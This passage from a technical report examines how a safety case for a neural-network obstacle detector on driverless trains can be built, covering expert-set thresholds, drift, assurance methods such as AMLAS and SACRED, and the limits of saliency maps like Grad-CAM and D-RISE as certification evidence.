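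A person detector would need its own goals, because its misses count directly towards the 1 percent target. Its labelling guidelines would have to specify, for instance, whether annotators mark people who are half hidden or very small in the image. If annotators leave out everyone less than 30 pixels tall, the detector can miss all those people without lowering its measured recall.

### How experts set the thresholds

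According to Zeller and Schnitzer, engineers often cannot determine how a concern about one component affects the safety of the whole system. The threshold for that component then depends on expert judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists. Schnitzer and colleagues add that fixed component thresholds can create false confidence, so team members should discuss the evidence and record why they consider it adequate.

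The track detector shows how a good score can mislead. On straight, level track, the track forms a triangle in the camera image, with its tip at the horizon. If the nearest visible point of the track is d₀ metres away, the part beyond distance d takes up this share of the triangle:

(d₀ / d)²

With d₀ = 100 m, the track beyond 500 m accounts for 4 percent of the track's pixels. A network that marks the track perfectly up to 500 m and marks none of it beyond that scores an IoU of 0.96. It would pass a threshold of 0.95, although a train at 120 km/h needs about 790 m to stop. Experts who know the braking distance would set a separate threshold for distant track.

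Experts also decide which goals need no test. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks with manipulated images because these are very unlikely according to the project's risk analysis. The corresponding verifiable requirement is that a team of experts approves the argument for the exclusion. For poor model design choices, they suggest that at least n independent experts approve the reasons for the design. Zeller and Schnitzer describe a data quality metric that also relies on experts, who have to interpret its three-dimensional histograms.

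A requirement can therefore be verifiable even if its threshold is poorly chosen. Engineers measure and correct repeatedly until the results meet the requirements. If they could also move the thresholds, they could make almost any result pass. Schnitzer and colleagues want the thresholds fixed before this process starts. An assessor would need to see when the team set each threshold and why.

### Which concerns the project could control

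Zeller and Schnitzer go through all 22 concerns. The table groups them by the kind of evidence they propose.

| Evidence | AI safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Metrics and tests of the data or the network | Discriminative data bias; inaccurate data labels; insufficient data representation; inappropriate data splitting; over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Reviews, documentation and defined processes | Inadequate specification of the ODD; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; inappropriate transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor model design choices |
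| Established engineering practice and tests of the integrated system | AI-related hardware issues; integration issues; operational data issues |
| Control not demonstrated | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty concerns; data drift |
| Set aside as irrelevant | Concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for the 17 concerns in the first three rows but give no thresholds or measured results. Their paper therefore shows that engineers could control these concerns, but not that the project did. Some of the 17 also depend on concerns that are still open. For example, Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness against poor light or dirt on the lens by altering real images. They acknowledge that engineers must then justify treating the altered images as realistic, which is part of the unsolved problem with synthetic data.

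**Synthetic data.** Schnitzer and colleagues propose comparing how well the network performs on real and synthetic images, and how strongly its internal units respond to each. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that adequately shows the concern about synthetic data is under control, and the project could not show this either.

**Corner cases** are rare or difficult situations within the ODD. Engineers would have to find them, show that the network handles them, and have a reliable way to recognise scenes in operation that its training did not cover. Meller and colleagues explain that a monitor for unfamiliar objects has trouble distinguishing real obstacles from harmless background objects.

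**Uncertainty.** Accounts differ on whether the project addressed uncertainty. Meller and colleagues name its assessment as a main principle of the safety architecture, while Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address the topic. They may be referring to different things. The fusion does pass on each detector's uncertainty, but engineers would also have to show that the figures are right, because the fusion uses them in its calculations. For instance, about 90 percent of the detections to which a detector assigns 90 percent confidence should be real objects.

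The scenes in front of the train can change after approval (data drift), for example when vegetation grows or workers get jackets in a new colour. A monitor would have to detect such changes and any resulting loss of performance. Methods for both exist, but the project did not apply them.

Counting misses would be too slow to reveal deterioration. If 100 trains each encounter one obstacle a year, a detector that misses 1 percent of obstacles averages one miss a year across the fleet, and one that has deteriorated to 3 percent averages three. But even at the 1 percent rate, three or more misses would occur by chance in about one year in twelve. On a driverless train, a miss may also go unnoticed unless it causes an accident. A useful monitor would therefore have to detect changes in the images.

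### Whether concept drift is irrelevant

Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same scene. Zeller and Schnitzer set it aside because they assume that obstacles will not change significantly over time. For example, they note that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train.

This argument is convincing for people, because an image that shows a person today will still show a person in 30 years. New clothes or vehicles change the scenes, which is data drift. The argument is weaker for large objects because the definition of an obstacle depends partly on rules. If an operator lowered the minimum size of object for which a train must brake, a box that the system had correctly ignored would count as a miss.

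Engineers from the same project were more cautious in an earlier paper. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) includes concept drift among the changes to look for in operation and lists new legislation as a reason to retrain a network. A safety case could treat stable definitions as an assumption and require engineers to check that assumption whenever the operating rules change.

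### What engineers must repeat when the model or data change

Manufacturers traditionally update railway safety software only every few months or years, because each reassessment takes a long time. Zeller and colleagues expect a learned detector to need updates throughout its life, for reasons such as new legislation, unexpected behaviour in service and changes in the surroundings.

They therefore designed a "safe MLOps" process. MLOps (machine learning operations) is a way of developing and running learned software in a continuous cycle. The safe version combines the EN 50126 railway life cycle with one life cycle for data and networks and another for safety work.

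Engineers first describe the operational design domain (ODD) and analyse the hazards. They prepare the data, then design, train and verify the network. After integrating it with the conventional software, they test the system in simulation and then on the intended computer with physical sensors. Field tests begin in shadow mode, in which the network runs on a train without controlling it. It later controls the train on test tracks. An independent assessor examines the safety case before the system enters service, and engineers use data from operation to develop the next version.

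Meller and colleagues require engineers to take every change to the network or its data through the whole assurance process. Retraining a network to recognise people in snow changes parameters throughout the network, so it may become worse at recognising people in sunshine. Testing it only in snow would not reveal this.

Software can do much of the repeated validation work. In the project's prototype, it calculated the metrics, compared the results with the thresholds and produced new validation reports. Another partner built a platform called SafAIre, which bridgefield's *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* describes as a system for repeatable tests with digitally signed reports. A signature helps an assessor confirm that nobody has altered a report, but it doesn't show that the test was suitable.

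Reviews and expert judgements are harder to repeat automatically, and Zeller and colleagues consider a safety analysis hardly possible without experts. They also leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. A retrained network, for example, may miss different people than before, even though it looks the same from outside. Reuse matters for costs because Regulation 402/2013 protects an accepted assessment only for the same system under comparable conditions.

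Frequent updates also weaken the test evidence if engineers reuse the same recordings. Suppose a detector must pass 299 recorded encounters without a miss. A version that misses 1 percent of obstacles passes about 5 percent of the time. If engineers try twelve such versions on the same recordings, the chance that at least one passes can rise to about 46 percent. Engineers would then need fresh encounters or a stricter limit to keep the claimed confidence.

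### AMLAS and the method of Roßbach and colleagues

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York that organises the argument by stage of development. Zeller and colleagues list six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. Engineers meet assurance requirements at each stage, and the method links the hazards of the whole system to the requirements for the learned component. Inaccurate labels would come under data management, whereas in the Landscape they have their own branch.

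Zeller and Schnitzer describe AMLAS as generic because it does not start from particular weaknesses of AI. They also point to a published safety case for a car's pedestrian detector. The detector's ODD was very narrow, yet the argument became huge and they could not tell whether it was complete. The two methods can be combined, and safe.trAIn based part of its development process on AMLAS.

Roßbach and colleagues proposed a method specifically for railways in 2024. As Zeller and Schnitzer summarise it, engineers describe the ODD in a structured vocabulary, generate test cases, evaluate the AI component and monitor it at run time. This links operating conditions to tests more directly. Zeller and Schnitzer again object that nobody can tell whether the resulting safety case is complete.

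### SACRED and the hazards of a particular line

SACRED (Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital Space) starts from what a train will meet on its line, whereas the Landscape starts from what can go wrong with the network. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) develops SACRED for a hypothetical GoA4 light railway in Berlin whose trains have cameras at the front. Siemens Mobility supported the work.

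The analysis has seven steps. Engineers turn the concept into a model of the operating environment, identify hazards, and check them with drivers or against accident reports. They then rank the hazards, plan what should happen if the system fails to detect one, and compare the design with available technology. The result is a "safe operating concept", which states the limits within which the train can run safely.

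The researchers distinguish physical hazards from digital ones, which concern how a computer represents the world. For example, a rock on the track would be a physical hazard, and a grey patch in the image that the detector takes for ballast would be a digital one. They leave a full account of this distinction to later work.

They also replace the ODD with an "operational domain model". An ODD lists the conditions a system can handle, so a manufacturer can exclude heavy snow. The domain model instead lists the hazards any train on the line should expect, so if it snows there, snow stays in the model and the operator needs a plan for it.

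Hunter and colleagues object to judging a detector by its average performance because the detector may fail consistently in a rare kind of situation. The objection also applies to safe.trAIn's 1 percent target, since a detector could meet it and still miss every person lying on the track if such encounters are rare enough.

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people from the British railway about its hazards. One, who works on safety for a union, alluded to the Stonehaven derailment, in which a train ran over debris from old earthworks. The researchers concluded that spotting the debris early would have been impractical. Better drainage and inspection would help more against such a hazard than a better detector, and engineers would not learn this from an analysis of the neural network alone.

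SACRED remains a proposal for obstacle detection. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) applies part of it in 25 runs of a driving simulator. The task was to predict the next use of power or brakes, so the runs provide no evidence about detecting obstacles.

### Can a list of concerns be complete?

The main objection to the Landscape is that engineers can address every concern on the list and still miss one that is not on it. Zeller and Schnitzer accept that such lists may be incomplete, but reply that a list drawn from the research literature reflects the state of the art and is comparable to established ways of identifying hazards. They recommend adding any new concerns that emerge from the use or the railway environment.

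The comparison is partly fair, because conventional hazard analysis cannot be proved complete either, and Regulation 402/2013 requires it to identify only reasonably foreseeable hazards. But conventional railway engineers have learned from many decades of accidents, and nobody has comparable experience with learned detectors on open main lines. The reply also weakens Zeller and Schnitzer's criticism of AMLAS and of Roßbach and colleagues, since their own method has the same limitation.

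The list of 22 concerns may be missing one, because it does not explicitly include the possibility that several networks miss the same person for the same reason. "Integration issues" could be read broadly enough to cover this, but Zeller and Schnitzer propose to control those issues through established software practice, which would not reveal shared gaps in training data. In safe.trAIn, the redundancy pillar has to deal with this problem.

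Even a complete list of concerns would not be sufficient. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can lose part of a concern when they break it down into goals. They add that controlling the concerns gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. That estimate has to come from tests of the whole system.

Such tests can also reveal weaknesses that nobody listed, but only if those weaknesses cause failures often enough. A weakness that causes a miss in one of every 1,000 encounters would probably not show up in a test of 299 encounters. Engineers could improve the list over time by tracing every failure in tests or service to a listed concern and adding a new concern when none fits.

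## What explanation evidence does the safety case need?

A safety case can show how often a detector misses obstacles without explaining individual detections. It needs explanations to support claims about why the detector finds people and whether it will still find them where nobody has tested it.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to "express important factors influencing" its results "in a way that humans can understand". *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom, adopts this definition for railways.

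The definition does not require the factors to be good ones. If a detector finds people by the blur over their faces and a saliency map makes this obvious, the detector is explainable but still unsafe. The definition also does not specify who must understand the factors or what they will do with that knowledge.

### Four uses of an explanation

| Use | Who receives the explanation | Claim it supports | What counts as failure | Could tests support the claim alone? |
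|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong cues during development | Developers | The detector does not depend on things that merely accompany people in the training images | Changing an irrelevant cue changes the result | Yes, once somebody suspects the cue |
| Supporting a claim in the safety case | Assessor | The detector succeeds for reasons that also hold in untested situations | The explanation reveals an irrelevant cue, or does not match what the network used | Only in part |
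| Diagnosing faults at run time | Monitoring software or control centre staff | The system notices when its detector is unreliable and reacts in time | The monitor overlooks a fault, reacts too late or stops the train needlessly | Yes |
| Investigating an incident | Investigators and the manufacturer | The manufacturer knows why the detector failed and has removed the cause | Removing the supposed cause does not bring the detection back | In part, by replaying and altering the recording |

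During development, explanations mainly help developers identify possible weaknesses to test. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce a saliency map for an image that a network classified as a train. The map highlights the bogie, the frame that carries the wheels. This is a sensible cue, but only a test can show whether the network still recognises a train when snow or tall grass hides the bogies.

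A wrong cue can also stay hidden behind a good average. Suppose 98 percent of the people in the test recordings wear orange safety jackets. The detector misses 0.1 percent of them, but 25 percent of people in ordinary clothes:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 25% ≈ 0.6%

This meets the 1 percent target. On a line where half the people wear ordinary clothes, the same detector would miss nearly 13 percent of people. The hard part is thinking to test whether the detector relies on the jackets. Once a developer does, 11 independent encounters with people in ordinary clothes are enough for a 96 percent chance of at least one miss.

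In the safety case, the claim concerns situations that the tests did not sample. If the detector responds to the shape of a human body, engineers have some reason to expect it to work at a station they never filmed. They have much less reason if it responds to the pattern of the ballast around the person. According to Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, the road vehicle standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a network decides on relevant data or on artefacts. A team can make the result of that analysis a pass or fail criterion. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

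*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such evidence from a network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In one image the network correctly reported missing metal, and the saliency map highlighted the dark line where the metal was missing. The researchers count this as evidence that the decision was valid. If the map had highlighted something else, they would have wanted a risk assessment, because the network might have found a feature unknown to the engineers or learned something that does not generalise.

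Their risk calculation, however, uses only test results. The network passed nine of 169 defective welds as sound, and counts like this determine the calculated risk. The saliency map they show is for a weld the network classified correctly, but an assessor would probably most want to understand the nine misses.

At run time, nobody needs to understand the signal that a monitor uses. Engineers can feed the monitor sound and faulty inputs and count its errors. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe one such signal, a certificate c that some methods can compute for a particular image x:

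f(x) = f(x + δ) whenever ‖δ‖ < c

Here f(x) is the network's result and δ is any change to the pixels. If c is small, slight noise could change the result, so the system can switch to a slower method or call for human help. But the certificate measures only how stable the result is. The network may fail to detect a person even when c is large, and the monitor would then raise no alarm.

Investigators have more time. If they have the raw sensor data and the exact software version, they can replay the train's approach, and the network will normally repeat its mistake. They can then brighten the scene, recolour a coat or remove a bush, and see which changes make the network detect the person. A saliency map may help them choose what to alter first. The train has to record continuously and keep the last minutes before a collision or an emergency stop, because the system cannot detect at the time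 that it has missed someone. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues name the search for root causes as a new use of explanations on railways, but give no example.

### What safe.trAIn offered as evidence

Two of the 22 AI safety concerns in safe.trAIn deal with explanations. Zeller and Schnitzer assign different evidence to each.

To address "lack of explainability", engineers are to evaluate the network's explainability while they train and verify it. The only source cited for these evaluations is a general survey of methods for interpreting machine learning, published by Linardatos and colleagues in 2021. An assessor can learn from the survey that such methods exist, but not which of them suits a person detector, what result would be good enough, or how the project's own detector performed.

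To address "inappropriate degree of transparency to stakeholders", Zeller and Schnitzer require documentation of the development process and data management over the system's whole life, and an end-user manual that describes the basics of how the model reaches its decisions. For a driverless train, the manual's readers would presumably be control centre staff and the operator's safety managers. An assessor can easily check that both documents exist and are complete. But the manual could describe the network correctly in general terms even if nobody had noticed that the network responds to safety jackets.

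Zeller and Schnitzer do not state a verifiable requirement for either concern. The documentation would help investigators find out which network was running on the day of an accident and which data was used to develop it, but not why the network missed the person. Neither concern includes a duty to keep the recordings investigators would need for that. The project's safety strategy also has the more ambitious goal that the system does the right things for the right reasons, and a literature survey does not show that the system meets it.

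### A verifiable requirement written out

The requirement below is an example written for this report and does not come from safe.trAIn. In it, faithfulness means how closely an explanation matches what the network actually used.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Concern | Lack of explainability |
| Goal | The person detector responds to the human figure and does not depend on the surroundings or on a safety jacket |
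| Sample | Engineers draw 93 independent encounters at random from recordings within the operational design domain (ODD) that nobody used for training or tuning. From each they take the first image in which the detector marks a person at least 36 pixels tall |
| Faithfulness check | Using a saliency method chosen in advance, engineers find the most influential tenth of the pixels in the detection box. Hiding these pixels lowers the detector's confidence more than hiding the same number of randomly chosen pixels in the box, averaged over 20 random choices |
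| Location check | At least 80 percent of the influential pixels lie on the person |
| Clothing check | The detector still marks the person after engineers have recoloured any safety jacket to look like ordinary clothing |
| Threshold | At most one of the 93 encounters fails any of the checks |
| Evidence | A report with all 93 images, their saliency maps and the results of each check |

If the detector passes, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of such encounters would pass all the checks. If it fails, they correct the cause and repeat the procedure with new encounters.

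The clothing check is an ordinary test. It is included because a jacket lies on the person, so a detector that responds only to orange cloth would pass the location check. Fresz and colleagues note that a highlighted area does not show whether the object's shape or its texture mattered. Like other tests on altered images, the clothing check also requires engineers to show that the images are realistic.

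A detector could pass the test and still miss many people, because the sample contains only people it found. The 80 and 95 percent figures are placeholders with no connection to the 1 percent target, so experts would have to justify them before the test.

### SAFEXPLAIN's railway case

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, gave explanations a larger role than safe.trAIn did. It had six partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The problem, according to the project's description in CORDIS, the EU's research database, is that functional safety relies on deterministic software that either passes or fails a test, while deep learning lacks explainability and traceability and depends on its data.

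The research centre Ikerlan was responsible for the railway case. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the task as detecting people and obstacles, both on the track and in the way of the train doors, and estimating their position. A person at a door is a few metres away and large in the image, but may be half hidden by other passengers, and the danger is that the door traps someone or the train departs too early. Good results at the doors would therefore be weak evidence that the system can detect people or obstacles on the track several hundred metres away.

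Ikerlan simulated the inputs and outputs of the algorithms to avoid buying expensive equipment and rebuilding complex subsystems. This is a reasonable way to test whether the software parts work together, but it does not show how the detector performs on a real line.

According to AIODP, explanations can help show certification authorities that engineers trained the detector properly and that it works as expected, and they can add diagnosis to redundant systems in operation. The project built explanations into the development process from the start, an approach that HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls "explainability by design". The project's safety life cycle, AI-FSM (Artificial Intelligence-Functional Safety Management), extends to the data and the trained network. *EXPLib*, an open-source library from RISE, the Swedish research institute in the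 consortium, collects explanation methods and describes how engineers can use their results in AI-FSM activities.

For operation, the project developed software that indicates whether a prediction deserves trust. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the work up to March 2024, distinguishes three reasons for doubt:

- The input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people.
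- The network gives unreliable predictions even though the input resembles its training data.
- The image contains too little information, for instance because objects overlap.

These signals would be useful to a braking system. But a warning that an image is unfamiliar does not identify the factors that led to a particular result, so it is only loosely an explanation in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989. When a project reports "explainable" components, an assessor should ask whether that means reasons for a detection or a measure of confidence in it.

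The project also designed different architectures depending on how much safety relies on the learned component, which may supply complementary information, intervene in safety management or carry out the safety function itself. A detector that decides whether a driverless train brakes would normally be in the last group, where the demands are highest.

Near the end of the project, the partners presented a small demonstrator built from interchangeable parts for prediction, supervision and diagnosis. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports that they showed it on a spacecraft docking with a satellite, where AI influences the decision but does not make it alone. The railway version helps find anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics, which is quite different from the task in Ikerlan's full case study.

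exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, is a more concrete result. The catalogue describes how the intended function should work in particular situations, with separate scenarios for cars, railways and aerospace. A triggering condition is a circumstance that can set off a failure, such as low sun behind a person. A catalogue of this kind could make explanation evidence more systematic, because engineers could examine the detector's explanations under each condition instead of choosing images that look convincing.

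The partners announced complete demonstrators for all three fields for September 2025. AIKO, the partner in charge of the space case, writes that the project validated its guidelines, libraries and tools in three case studies. No measured results for the railway detector appear to be public, including its miss rate and any test of whether its explanations helped an assessor. SAFEXPLAIN therefore sets out in detail where explanations fit in the life cycle, but there is so far no public evidence that they improved the safety case for a train.

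### Does the argument need explanations at all?

Railway law does not settle what explanation evidence a safety case needs, and engineers disagree. SAFEXPLAIN treats explanations as certification evidence, an idea that predates the project. A contribution to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) argues for "Explainability first!", at least from the viewpoint of external safety assessors. It concludes that because a neural network breaks the chain from safety requirements to code and tests, engineers must find ways to explain why such a system is safe before anyone certifies it.

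Explaining why a system is safe involves more than explaining its individual detections, and test results or an analysis of redundancy can also contribute. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) states that deep learning has no standard certification path, partly because its interpretability is limited. Saliency maps would not necessarily provide one. If someone has checked their faithfulness, they can support the claim that a detector relies on sensible cues, but even many good maps cannot show that it misses at most 1 percent of obstacles.

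In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people with some knowledge of both AI certification and explanation methods, who were more sceptical about the value of explanations for certification. Fresz and colleagues conclude that explanations help developers find biases and failures but will probably have limited impact on certification. Certification relies on complete and correct information about a system, whereas a saliency map is incomplete by design and may be wrong.

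Developers often choose explanation methods that are easy to use. The interviewees commonly used SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the result, although they doubted its reliability. During development, a misleading explanation mostly wastes time because a test can refute it, but in a safety case it could lead an assessor to accept a false claim.

The interviews are limited evidence for railways. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and withheld most details of their backgrounds to keep them anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many had worked on trains.

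Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who are engineers at Alstom, also doubt explanations produced after training, because these may not match the model's actual reasoning. SHAP, for instance, is likely to misrepresent a model when its inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. They therefore consider models that are interpretable by design, such as linear models and decision trees, the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation at present. They point to a rule-based expert system for railway interlocking described in 1991.

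This standard works for a function that engineers can write down as rules. It is much harder to meet for recognising a person among millions of pixels, which is why developers turned to neural networks. The three-layer person detector in safe.trAIn is a compromise, because even a small network learns its parameters from data. The Alstom engineers also want to use explanations of individual predictions in operation. This is consistent with their advice if engineers use the explanations to look for faults, but not if the safety case depends on them.

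Other approaches try to build a safety case that doesn't depend on the network's reasoning. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a monitor for AI in cars that engineers can verify. It detects failures of the learned component and brings the vehicle into a safe state, so the safety case relies on the monitor even if the AI fails without any sign of a fault. CLEARSY's controller for track recognition follows the same idea.

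The strength of this argument depends on the monitor's coverage, the share of failures it catches. If a detector misses a share m of obstacles and the monitor catches a share k of those misses in time, what remains is

m × (1 − k)

If a detector misses a person in 5 percent of encounters, a monitor must catch 80 percent of those misses to bring the combined miss rate down to 1 percent. To show that the monitor does this with 95 percent confidence, engineers need 14 independent misses, all of which the monitor catches. Collecting them takes about 280 encounters, nearly as many as testing the whole system directly. Pairing a detector with a monitor can work without any explanation of the detector if the monitor, unlike CLEARSY's controller, has its own evidence that a person is there. Otherwise the architecture supports only a claim about how the system reacts to faults that the monitor can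 recognise.

A safety case can also rely mainly on statistics. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) bases its argument on the generalisation error, how often a network is wrong on inputs it has not seen before. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the prior knowledge they can defend, for example that they are 90 percent sure the failure rate is below a certain value. They then take the worst distribution of failure rates that fits this statement and update it with the test results.

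Explanations could help justify the initial 90 percent confidence in such a calculation. If engineers had good evidence that the detector responds to human figures, they might defend a higher starting confidence and need fewer tests to reach the same conclusion. But they would have to justify the size of the increase, which even convincing saliency maps do not quantify.

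## How are saliency maps made for a detector, and what can they show?

A saliency map can show that a detector's confidence that it has found a person depends on something next to that person. It cannot show what the detector recognised in a highlighted area, and some methods produce convincing maps that hardly depend on the detector. Engineers therefore need to test a method on their own detector before using its maps in a safety case.

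### From the output back to the pixels

The simplest method measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If S(x) is the output for the image x, the map is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, so the method is fast. The maps are often noisy. SmoothGrad, a common variant, reduces the noise by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their maps.

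A gradient describes only small changes, which can be misleading. Suppose a score is the sum of a head cue and a leg cue, capped at 1, and both cues have the value 1. A slight reduction in either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, although the score would fall to zero without the two cues. Integrated gradients, as defined by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty baseline image x̄ to the real image:

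E(x) = (x − x̄) × mean of ∂S/∂x between x̄ and x

In the example, each cue now gets 0.5. But if the baseline is a black image, the factor (x − x̄) is zero for every black pixel, however much that pixel affects the network's output. So the map for a person in black clothes at night could be nearly blank where the person stands.

**Grad-CAM** uses the network's internal feature maps instead of the pixels. A feature map is a coarse grid of values that show how strongly a learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives each feature map A_k a weight, which is the average gradient of the output over its cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values:

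α_k = mean of ∂S/∂A_k over all cells

map = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k)

Finally, the software stretches this grid to the size of the image, which makes the map look smoother but adds no detail. In many networks, each cell of the last feature maps covers 32 × 32 pixels of the image. The adult who is 7 pixels high at 790 m with the 60° lens is about 2 pixels wide and fills roughly 15 of the 1,024 pixels in a cell. At that distance the cell is 7.3 m wide, so it can contain the person, both rails and part of the next track. If the map highlights the cell, it doesn't show which of these influenced the detector. Even a layer with 8-pixel cells would be too coarse for this person.

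**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts with the output value and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i × w_ij / Σ_k a_k × w_kj) × R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and R is the relevance. If a unit with a relevance of 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, those units get relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so in this basic form the pixels' shares add up to the output. Practical versions adjust the rule slightly, for instance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

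Adebayo and colleagues point out that, for one common type of network without bias terms, a standard form of LRP is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by its gradient. In such a network, LRP gives black pixels no relevance either. LRP also needs a propagation rule for every kind of layer, as Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) note in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, so engineers cannot always apply it to a new network without extra work.

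In safe.trAIn, Hochschule Düsseldorf combined LRP with QI², which measures how complex the relation is between a dataset's inputs and outputs. In the university's final report, Geerkens and Sieberichs describe LRP as a building block of a safety argument, but they give no LRP results for the obstacle detector. The team also considered a run-time monitor based on QI² but set it aside for lack of resources.

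### What changes when the output is a box

To make a saliency map for a detector, engineers have to choose both a box and which of its numbers to explain. With a classifier they only have to choose a class, because the classifier gives each class one score for the whole image. A detector proposes many boxes, each with four coordinates, a probability for every class and often an objectness score, which is the confidence that the box contains any object. The software then discards low-scoring boxes and, where several overlap strongly, keeps only the highest-scoring one.

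In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) computed separate maps for the class and for the edges of the bounding box. The maps for the top and bottom edges could be useful on a train that estimates distance from the height of a box, because they show which pixels determine that height.

Saliency methods designed for classifiers can fail to separate one detection from another. Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and found that the map for one detection highlighted all objects of similar categories. The map for a person on the track near a station might therefore also highlight everyone on the platform.

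Their own method, D-RISE, explains one chosen detection and needs no access to the inside of the network. It extends RISE, a method for classifiers by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) that has nothing to do with the Swedish institute of the same name. D-RISE works in four steps:

1. The software creates several thousand random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 × 16 cells, in which every cell has a 50 percent chance of staying visible. The software enlarges the grid, softens its edges and shifts it by a random amount.
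2. It puts each mask over the image and runs the detector on the result.
3. It compares the boxes proposed for the masked image with the target, which is the detection to be explained. The similarity of the closest match becomes the mask's weight.
4. It multiplies every mask by its weight and adds them up. Pixels that tended to be visible when the detector came close to the target get high values.

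The similarity is a product of three factors:

similarity = IoU of the two boxes × similarity of their class probabilities × objectness

Suppose one mask leaves most of a person visible and the three factors are 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. The mask's weight is then 0.68. Another mask hides the legs, so the detector proposes a shorter box with lower confidence. The factors are 0.5, 0.95 and 0.8, and the weight is 0.38. If a mask hides the person completely and no proposal overlaps the target, the weight is zero.

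D-RISE is slow because the detector has to process every masked image. With 5,000 masks, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, another common detector, on a graphics processor of the time. A train at 120 km/h covers 2.3 km in 70 seconds. Newer hardware and better sampling help, and *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes a different masking method that takes half the computing time of earlier ones. But such methods still need thousands of detector runs per image, so they are suitable for the laboratory rather than for a moving train.

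The masks also limit how much detail the map can show. In an image 4,000 pixels wide, a cell of a 16 × 16 grid is 250 pixels wide, while an adult at 790 m is only 49 pixels high even with the 10° lens. Most masks therefore hide or show the whole person. The map can then show that the detector needs the area around the person, but not whether it used the head, the jacket or the ballast beside them. Finer masks would help, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that avoiding speckled maps then takes many more masks. Engineers could restrict fine masks to the area around the person, but the map would then show nothing about cues elsewhere in the image.

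*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, states that RISE's soft masks produce smooth maps that agree better with human explanations. Because the smoothness comes from the masks, it is not evidence that the map matches what the network used.

D-RISE maps made on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, showed that detectors used ski poles to find skis and the tap to find a sink, although both were outside the objects' bounding boxes. For people, the upper body was more important on average than the rest of the body. A railway engineer could take this as a reason to test the detector on people whose upper body is hidden or who are lying down.

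### How to explain a miss

When a detector misses a person, there is no detection to explain, so the reviewer has to supply a target. The most natural choice is the box that an annotator drew around the missed person, with the class "person" and the maximum objectness score. D-RISE can use any box as a target, and the resulting map shows which parts of the image, when visible, bring the detector's proposals closer to the detection it should have made.

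Petsiuk and colleagues made a saliency map for a backpack that their detector missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They conclude that the network had found useful features and that the failure probably happened later, for example when the software discarded overlapping boxes. They suggest that if a map highlights nothing relevant, the network has not learned the necessary features.

Engineers can check the first of these conclusions without a map, by looking through the proposals for a box around the person and finding the step that removed it. The second is less certain, because the masks hide about half of the image. If the network responds only weakly to a distant person, covering part of that person may remove the response, and the map will be blank even though the network has learned something relevant.

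A bright map can also mislead. Suppose two track workers stand close together and the detector finds only one of them. The detected worker's box has an IoU of 0.3 with the missed worker's box, a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, which multiply to a weight of 0.26. A weak proposal for the missed worker might have an IoU of 0.7 but an objectness of only 0.1, which gives a weight of about 0.07. D-RISE uses the proposal with the highest weight, so the map mainly explains how the detector found the detected worker. Engineers can prevent this by excluding proposals that fit another labelled person better.

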